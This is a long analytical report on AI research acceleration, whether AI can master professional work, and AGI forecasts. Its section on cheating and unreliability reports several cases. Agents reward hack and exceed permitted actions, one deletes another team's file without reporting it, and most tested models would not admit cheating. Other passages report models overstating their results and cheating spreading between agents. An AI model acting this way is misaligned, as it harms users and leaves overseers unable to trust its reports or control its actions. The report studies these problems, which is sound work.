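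The answer also depends heavily on how much experiments matter. Greenblatt's preferred formula gives labour an exponent of 0.55, so doubling overall progress requires a labour uplift of about 5.3. He finds exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the required uplift is 21 at 0.3 and 3.7 at 0.7.

Cotra notes that her figure of ten agrees surprisingly well with informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who said in October that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, with good reason. In a METR experiment in 2025, open-source programmers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. People may also confuse speed with value. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to two times as much value.

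METR's Kwa (2026) estimated the growth in research output from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, they added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, their overall output would have grown by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The result barely changes if extra code is a better or worse substitute for other research work. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps less with the most important code, and to about 2 if AI-written code is also wordier. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. AI may have become more helpful between that quarter and October, but reaching a factor of ten would have required a very rapid change.

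### Could extra experiments explain the acceleration?

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic may have sped up partly by running more experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used to train models, but not in the computation used to test ideas. If a company's researchers suddenly had more ideas worth testing, it would have an obvious reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the computation used for experiments relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by 24% without any help from AI.

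Tadepalli also questions whether anyone at an AI company behaves as though AI had made them many times faster. With a sevenfold uplift, Greenblatt's formula implies that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experimental computation than give up its best AI models. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computation, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. In Greenblatt's formula, losing 30% of computation slows research by about 15%, which a labour uplift of about 1.3 would offset. An uplift that small would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%, though Tadepalli thinks the true effect is somewhat larger.

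The OpenAI answers probably understate the full uplift, because they measure the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already a useful research assistant, rather than over having no AI. The researchers also work for a different company. But even if GPT-5.2 provided an uplift of 1.5, the total would be only about two, far below Cotra's figure of ten.

To help compare the two accounts, the table uses Greenblatt's formula to calculate the labour uplift that each possible acceleration would require. Every figure would be higher if we accounted for easier ideas being used up.

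| Overall speed-up | Labour uplift needed if experimental computation is on trend | Labour uplift needed if it is twice the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 |

Tadepalli's uplift of 1.3, with twice the expected experimental computation, gives the speed-up of 1.4 that METR found across all developers. Kwa's uplift of 2.5, with the same extra computation, gives a speed-up of 1.84, close to METR's main estimate for Anthropic. An uplift of two to four therefore seems more likely than either 1.3 or ten. AI could still account for more than half of the acceleration, but probably for less than METR's 80%. Anthropic could narrow this down by publishing how much computation it uses for experiments.

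If AI assistance caused most of the acceleration, better models should speed up research further. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation then implies superintelligence within a year. If much of the acceleration came from giving researchers more chips, Anthropic can repeat the gain only by buying more chips or diverting them from training and customers.

### Engineering is ahead of judgement

OpenAI's results partly explain why AI can be very useful to researchers and still be far from replacing them. Its agents' unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled to 46% between March and October, but success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference, the process of running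 a finished model.

If the 46% applied to all research work and the agents' share took no human time, researchers would get through their work 1 / (1 − 0.46), or about 1.9, times as fast. They would gain less if they had to check every result and redo the failures, and more if AI also helped with tasks it couldn't finish alone. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. It also expected the overall pace of progress to rise less than its measures of research activity.

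Two studies tested whether AI could carry out a research project from start to finish. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the human method, an AI system teaches itself from its own mistakes. The models had never seen this method, and they could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew of the method.

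This was a hard comparison for the models because Epoch AI chose a human idea that had worked, and most ideas human researchers try also fail. One training method is also a very small sample. In the other study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results.

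Both studies fit what METR found at Anthropic, where AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers there described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon be able to. For now, AI mainly lets people test more of their own ideas. As it takes over the engineering, choosing good ideas becomes a larger share of the remaining work, and the speed-up will level off unless AI becomes good at choosing them too.

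### The condition for an intelligence explosion

Suppose AI eventually does all AI research, including choosing which ideas to pursue, while the number of chips stays fixed. Progress will then accelerate only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the amount of useful research AI can do in a month.

The threshold is a doubling because new ideas keep getting harder to find. If each round of improvement takes twice as much research as the last, AI must work at least twice as fast to finish the next round in the same time.

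The table shows two examples. In both, the first round takes 12 months and each later round requires twice as much research. For simplicity, AI improves only at the end of each round.

| Round | Capacity triples: length of round | Capacity at the end | Capacity grows by half: length of round | Capacity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 3× | 12 months | 1.5× |
| 2 | 8 months | 9× | 16 months | 2.3× |
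| 3 | 5.3 months | 27× | 21 months | 3.4× |
| 4 | 3.6 months | 81× | 28 months | 5.1× |
| 5 | 2.4 months | 243× | 38 months | 7.6× |

The five rounds get progressively shorter and take about two and a half years in total when capacity triples, but they get longer and take almost ten years when it grows by only half. If capacity exactly doubled, every round would take 12 months and progress would be exponential.

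AI can be extremely useful for research and still be below the threshold for a self-sustaining loop. Automating research could cause one large jump in the pace of progress, which would then gradually slow as new ideas became harder to find. Companies are also buying more chips, so progress could keep accelerating even if the loop were too weak to sustain itself. Kwa calculates that if computation grew eightfold in two years and the labour uplift reached 3.5, research would go about five times as fast, not counting the slowdown from harder ideas.

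### Is the loop strong enough?

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, breaks the loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he considers how METR's findings affect each link.

The evidence most clearly strengthens the link from better AI to more research labour. Anthropic's models gained about two years' worth of progress on the index in one year, and METR's report implies that this gain added more research labour than Davidson would have expected. But if Tadepalli is right about experimental computation, AI provided less labour than Davidson assumes, and this link looks weaker.

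Davidson changed his mind only slightly about whether extra labour greatly increases the total research effort. Progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training computation, which is evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless computation also grows faster. But a shortage of computation might still limit progress to several times today's pace, and a doubling of the pace is too small to test that. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, so researchers couldn't discover or use them without larger training runs.

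Davidson became a little more confident that research effort produces better AI, because part of the acceleration seems to have come from progress being easier than people expected. Someone who doubts that AI provided much labour should raise their confidence by more, since AI labour would then explain less of the acceleration. This doesn't follow if hiring or computing power for experiments also grew unusually fast, as Tadepalli suspects. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion is now more likely but could still go either way. He is less convinced than the AI Futures Project, which used METR's findings in its latest forecasts.

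Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If strength means the number of times capacity doubles when research effort doubles, today's figure would be 0.1 to 0.2, and doubling the effort would raise capacity by only 7–15%. He argues that real research is much harder than tests suggest, and that each further gain requires exponentially more resources. Companies might therefore need better AI just to maintain their current pace.

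Naam wrote this in September, before METR's assessment, and one of his arguments was that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's results weaken that argument, since AI at Anthropic seems to have done more than keep progress at its old pace. They don't refute his main claim, because a weak feedback loop could also produce a one-time doubling of the pace. He would find it much harder to explain acceleration that continued through 2027 without unusual growth in the computing power used for experiments. In November he still held his view, citing data from OpenAI and Google, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the evidence that might change it.

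### Computation, data and retraining time

Even a strong loop would run into practical limits. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

Computation is probably the most important limit. In the first example above, AI's effective research capacity triples in each round. Suppose instead that only its labour triples, while the computation for experiments stays fixed. Under Greenblatt's formula, capacity then grows by a factor of 3^0.55, or about 1.8. This is below the threshold, so each round takes longer than the last. AI labour would have to grow about 3.5-fold per round for progress to accelerate. AI could partly compensate by designing experiments that need less computation or predicting which ones will fail,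 but the AI systems doing the research also need chips. The median OpenAI researcher already uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000.

A shortage of useful training data could also slow the loop. Companies can produce more practice material for coding and proofs by spending more on computation. But training research judgement may require a large experiment for each idea, and extra AI labour doesn't speed up those experiments much.

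Finally, new models take time to train. If a full training run takes three months, a new model can't be trained within the last round of the faster example, which lasts 2.4 months. Companies could improve existing models with shorter bursts of training. They could also use more efficient algorithms to finish a full run sooner, but they would give up some of the capability those algorithms could have added in a longer run. Training time would limit the speed of an intelligence explosion but wouldn't necessarily prevent one. If capacity tripled with every three-month run, it would still grow 81-fold in a year.

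## Would AI that can do AI research also do most other work?

AI that could do AI research would not automatically be able to do most other work, though it could help companies build AI that can. Forecasts of very rapid change often treat the step from the Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI as another research problem that automated researchers would solve quickly. Tadepalli calls this a key assumption of the AI Futures Project's model and points out that METR's findings at Anthropic, which cover only the pace of AI research, don't test it. Someone who expects progress to stall outside AI research can accept all of METR's findings and still have long timelines.

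Today's models can be excellent at research and poor at another profession. Researchers at Berkeley deleted the key code from 48 published computer science papers and asked AI agents to write something better than the original. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of them (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*). The same model passed only 9.2% of its attempts at professional tax assignments in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a set of tests that imitate whole working tasks. The two tests have different pass marks, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

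### How automated researchers could master other fields

A company makes a model better at some kind of work by collecting examples, building practice tasks, finding ways to grade the results and adjusting the training. All of this is AI research. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher could run many copies of it on law, medicine and accounting at the same time. For accounting, the copies might invent client records with known errors, train a model to find the errors, see which ones it misses and write harder cases.

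An AI that can do AI research would, by definition, have research taste, so it would already have learned at least one skill that is hard to grade. People become competent accountants after seeing perhaps a few thousand cases, which suggests that learning the job doesn't require a vast amount of information. If AI needs far more examples than people do, the automated researchers would be working on better training methods, which might close that gap.

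General models have also been improving in several fields at once. The table shows how successive models scored on Surge AI's finance and healthcare tests.

| Older and newer model | Finance | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | 23.8% → 42.5% | 22% → 48.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | 18.3% → 36.5% | 11.2% → 31.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.5 | 4.5% → 40.5% | 2.8% → 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol | 11.8% → 33.5% | 4.4% → 25.2% |

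This is good evidence that progress isn't confined to software, but weaker evidence that skill in one field carries over to others. AI companies buy practice material for many professions from firms such as Surge AI, and the gains may come mostly from that material. If so, automated researchers would still need accountants and nurses to supply or check it.

### Tests on office and freelance work

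OpenAI's GDPval is the broadest of the well-known tests. Epoch AI describes it as 1,320 tasks from 44 mainly digital occupations, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Experts rank the AI's work against a professional's without knowing which is which. In September 2025, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's on 47.6% of 220 tasks, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). By December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) examines this result with sample tasks.

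The latest scores come from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm that runs its own version of GDPval. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, ten points ahead of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro in third place. These are Elo ratings, which rank models by judging their work in pairs, so they can't be compared with the earlier percentages. Under the usual Elo formula, a ten-point lead means winning only about 51% of pairings.

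AI does much worse on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects such as a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects, half of which took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's. At launch, the best AI passed on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that rise came from a better set-up, including professional software and a second AI to criticise drafts. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable.

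The Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the gap between the two tests largely to their instructions. GDPval's tasks are self-contained and described in detail, while freelance clients leave much unstated. The outputs also differ, since GDPval's tasks call for documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while many freelance projects require video, audio or 3D design. The Remote Labor Index therefore probably understates how much ordinary office work AI can do, and GDPval probably overstates it, because in a real office somebody has to work out what the task is.

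Time horizons don't help predict which freelance projects AI can do. The Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours.

Unstated requirements cause trouble even in programming, where AI is strongest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether the people who maintain a software project would accept an AI's changes to it. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. A typical prompt might mention a bug in one place when the same bug exists in another, and a thorough programmer would fix both. A solution that breaks an essential requirement scores zero, and others earn partial credit, so the score isn't the share of changes a maintainer would accept. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%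 in October, two weeks before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 improved at coding.

### Feedback and data from outside the laboratory

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge. It set the AI judge's pass mark so that older models scored about the same as they had with human judges, 3.3%. But the AI judge passed far too many projects by newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with the 6.3% that people had passed. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its own crude 3D model, which anyone who opened the 3D model would have noticed.

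Automated researchers would need judges like this to train AI without people. Training strengthens whatever the judge approves, so using a judge that misses fakes would produce a model that is good at faking. Better AI should make better judges, and even this one ranked the models nearly correctly. But the automated researchers would still have to ask real clients to find out whether a judge's standards matched theirs.

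Many jobs also depend on information that exists only inside organisations, such as why a firm stopped offering a service or which of its suppliers can't be trusted. AI companies could buy some of this information or gather it as their customers use AI. That takes negotiation and, in medicine or banking, often legal permission. Faster AI research doesn't speed up either of these much.

Feedback that arrives slowly is harder to buy. A thousand copies of an AI could gather a thousand years of work experience in one year, but they couldn't learn this year whether a tax return will survive an audit two years from now. Human professionals face the same problem and still become good at their jobs by studying rules, old cases and their colleagues' corrections. These obstacles therefore seem more likely to delay AI in office work than to block it permanently. The delay could be short in fields with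 plenty of written cases, but it could last years where the important knowledge was never written down. Tadepalli finds this kind of bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't studied it enough to take a firm position.

### A tax accountant's work, task by task

Tax accounting is a useful example because it is almost entirely digital and has detailed written rules. AI can already do some of the clerical work. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms and update customer records. Surge AI's tests closely resemble several harder parts of the job.

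| Part of the job | Closest test | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Following the firm's policies | Tasks governed by a 100-page company handbook | 52.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Working through a client's spreadsheets | Questions about professional workbooks | 38.3% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Reading a client's documents | Questions about professional PDF files | 35% (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| Preparing a complete piece of tax work | 50 assignments with 1,789 files | 10.8% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |

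An attempt at a complete assignment passes only if it meets 95% of the marking criteria, and the AI must notice problems the client has overlooked. Suppose an assignment has ten steps, a mistake in any of them causes it to fail, and mistakes are independent. An AI that gets each step right 80% of the time will pass about 11% of assignments. At 95% per step it will pass 60%, and at 99% it will pass 90%. A low score on whole assignments can therefore rise very quickly once individual steps become fairly reliable.

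Reliability also determines whether using the AI saves any time. If an assignment takes an accountant ten hours, checking the AI's version takes two, and failed versions have to be redone from scratch, the average time in hours is:

2 + 10 × (1 − p)

Here p is the AI's chance of success. At 10.8%, the accountant spends 10.9 hours and would do better without the AI. The break-even point is 20%, and at 60% the job takes six hours. Part of a failed attempt is often usable, so AI can be worth using even below 20%, especially for single steps.

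Law has a similar gap. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model scored 55.3% on a test of legal research but 6.7% on the company Harvey's test of legal agents.

These tests leave out other parts of the accountant's job. An accountant who asks about an unexplained bank transfer may discover that the client has a second business. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that requires direct contact with clients, so it can't show how well AI would handle that conversation. Somebody must also take responsibility if the return is wrong. Better AI would help with the conversation, but regulators, insurers and clients decide who can take responsibility, and they may want a human signature long after the AI makes fewer mistakes than the person signing.

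### Cheating and unreliability

An employer can hand over a job completely only if the AI succeeds consistently and reports its failures honestly. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) gave seven leading models 100 programming tasks and ran each model five times per task. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full marks in all five runs. Pigott selected the tasks because they were hard for current models, so they should do better on everyday work.

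AI systems also sometimes cheat, by reward hacking or by doing things they aren't permitted to do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often this happens in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

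Even at the lowest rate, 0.8% per task, an agent has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. Real tasks may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios do. But an employer who can't tell which tasks the AI cheated on has to check all of them, which uses up much of the time the AI saved. Asking the AI whether it cheated may not help. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

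Cheating can also spread when agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A company that replaced a whole department with AI agents would therefore need to catch cheating and also keep examples of it out of the agents' shared records.

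These problems may not last. OpenAI tested whether models would go beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The large differences between models in Gray Swan's results also suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But it is harder to know whether a model has stopped cheating altogether or only in ways that testers recognise.

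### Physical work

AI could be Top-Expert-Dominating without being able to do physical work, but it would need that ability to replace most workers in construction, care or farming. General-purpose models are getting better at physical work. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 made substantial progress on robotics tests before its release.

A robot has to be very reliable to be worth using, though. One that packs factory parts correctly 96% of the time would need help about 40 times a day if it handled 1,000 parts. Home carers and plumbers also work in less orderly places than a factory, and in a different room every day.

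Robots may lag behind because movement and perception, which people find easy, can take far more computation than logic or mathematics, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) estimates that a reasoning task takes 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations, while skilled handling of objects takes 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations every second. In the paper's numerical example, computers can take over mental work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92.

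Those dates mean little, because the example starts with only 10²² operations a year for all the world's AI chips. Training GPT-4 took about 2,000 times as many. The order is more believable, and it depends on more than computation. Automated researchers could improve a robot's software quickly and copy it to every machine at once, but companies would still have to build, install and maintain the machines.

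## When do forecasters expect it, and how accurate have they been?

Current median forecasts for AGI range from the next few years to after 2050. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Six months earlier, a large expert panel's answers implied only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Differences in definitions and survey dates explain some of this gap, but most of it seems to be real disagreement. Almost every group has recently underestimated AI's progress on tests, while forecasts of small effects on output and employment have been accurate so far.

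### The main forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the expert panel, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting events.

In its December 2024 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. The median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

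Company leaders give much earlier dates. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", roughly a system smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction but argues it is unlikely to come true.

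| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Forecast | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Late 2028 to late 2029 | None stated |
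| Anthropic | 2025 | "Powerful AI" | By early 2027 | None stated |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | Four-part test that includes robotics | Median 2033, 25% by 2029 | None |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, defined as AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work | Median 2050, 25% by 2039 | AGI arrives before 2100 (80% likely) |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as LEAP experts | Median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 (80% likely) |
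| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | Median about 2054 | None stated |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Unaided machines beat humans at every task | Median 2047 | Science continues without disruption |

A Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), says Hassabis described AGI in April as very likely within five years, and in June as three to five years away. Its title says he then shortened his forecast to two to three years, which moved his latest date from 2031 to 2029 in six months. By contrast, 80,000 Hours notes that in the year to February 2026, the dates by which Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% and a 50% chance of arriving both moved two years later.

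Every group of forecasters has weaknesses. Company leaders can see unreleased systems, but they need to attract investors. Metaculus forecasters seem to be unusually interested in AI, as do the participants in a 2025 forecasting exercise that Epoch AI analysed, half of whom expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030. Published researchers are a broader group, but they don't necessarily know how to forecast, and some of their answers are hard to reconcile. In 2023, their median estimate was a 10% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043, yet they gave a 50% chance of AI doing every task better than people by 2047.

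### How the AI Futures Model turns trends into dates

The AI Futures Project has the most explicit method. Its model first estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive, then simulates how automated research speeds up later progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, describes three ways to estimate the coder's arrival date.

The group's favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI provides no help, so the simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

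months until Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at the Automated Coder milestone, and d is the doubling time of u − 1 in months. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. On those estimates, u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings and takes 21 months. The table shows how changing one input at a time affects the result.

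| Inputs | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |

The shorter doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, those figures imply a doubling every two months, but the group lengthened it to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The present uplift of 1.04, roughly his lower bound, comes from a METR experiment.

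The revenue method relates the leading AI company's sales to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points so far, and scores are rising by about 15 points a year. The forecaster then guesses how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. Suppose the guess is $1 trillion a year. Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of about $65 billion in September 2026, so it would reach $1 trillion in November 2027 if revenue kept growing tenfold a year, or in spring 2028 if growth slowed to sixfold. But revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers, so it is an indirect measure of the models' ability.

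The third method estimates how much effective compute AI needs to reach a chosen time horizon. The group gives this method less weight than uplift because nobody knows which horizon would be enough.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is arguably a bit less impressive because he guessed the thresholds for all three. The group also admits that it may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views.

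The forecasters then adjust the model's results using their own judgement. Brendan Halstead, for example, thought the 70% chance it gave of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that the group's overall views are only partly based on its modelling.

### Revisions since "AI 2027"

The group's dates have moved both later and earlier since Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than the two men had assumed. In August their dates moved slightly earlier again.

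The group also compares events with its scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as "AI 2027" had predicted, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. At the lower pace, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029.

METR's assessment of Anthropic led to a much larger revision in November. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. In August he had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. In November all the forecasters in the group expected one during 2027, and they supported this with several calculations.

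| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

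These estimates rely heavily on data from one company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. A result that had less than a 4% chance under a model may also mean that the measurement is wrong. The last method assumes the measurement is right, because it keeps only simulations that match it. Thomas Kwa estimates that AI has multiplied researchers' output by 2.5. In Ryan Greenblatt's formula, that would imply a speed-up of about 1.4 rather than 1.7, and so a later date.

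Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind has caught up on public tests, although its reported research automation is closer to OpenAI's than to what METR describes at Anthropic. If AI assistance were already decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have struggled to catch up. DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

Other observers shifted their forecasts in the same direction as the AI Futures Project, but by less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

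### LEAP's much later answer

Because LEAP's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, the overall chance by 2039 is the 80% chance that it arrives at all times the 25% chance that it then does so by 2039:

0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20

The same calculation gives 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

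The same panel expected AI to have a large impact much sooner. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would be comparable to that of agriculture or greater. A few very high answers can pull an average above the median, which may explain part of the difference from 20%. But some panellists probably expect AI to transform society before it can match professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If so, a government that looked only at the AGI question could underestimate how soon the panel expects large changes.

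### Why the two forecasts are so far apart

Different definitions explain little of the gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project. Top-Expert-Dominating AI requires at least as much ability as LEAP's AGI, since it has to match the best experts rather than the 90th percentile. LEAP also requires that the system be on sale at a limited cost and that most panellists agree it qualifies. If these requirements delayed recognition by three years, LEAP's answers would imply a 20% chance of the underlying ability by 2036, still far below the AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance before 2028.

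Definitions matter more in the AI Impacts surveys, where researchers' median forecasts for two descriptions of full automation were 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this gap as evidence that wording strongly affects their answers.

LEAP's experts also answered before the autumn's mathematical breakthroughs and METR's report. A new survey would probably give earlier dates, though panellists had been changing their minds slowly. In the nine months before the spring survey, experts' average forecast of AI's impact rose by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. But the AI Impacts median moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and a shift of that size would bring LEAP's conditional median to 2037.

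The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, whereas LEAP's question allows for regulation, war or anything else. This could matter a lot, but it would explain the whole gap only if a delay were very likely. Someone who gave AGI a 90% chance by 2039 without a slowdown would need to see a 78% chance of a delay past that year to end up at 20%.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about AI itself, especially whether automated researchers could quickly master other kinds of work. Experts also disagree among themselves. In 2025, a quarter of the LEAP experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

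### How accurate the forecasts have been

The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026, about 28 years before the AI Impacts median forecast for solving a Millennium Prize problem with AI. Todd compares many other recent forecasts with what happened. The table combines some of his examples with forecasts by LEAP and Ajeya Cotra.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
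| FrontierMath score (Todd, August 2025) | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Hard LiveCodeBench Pro score (LEAP experts, late 2025) | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey |
| 80% time horizon (LEAP experts, spring 2026) | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May |
| 50% time horizon (Cotra, January 2026) | 24 hours by end of 2026 | About 40 hours by November |
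| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Output and employment (most forecasters) | No large effects yet | No large effects yet |

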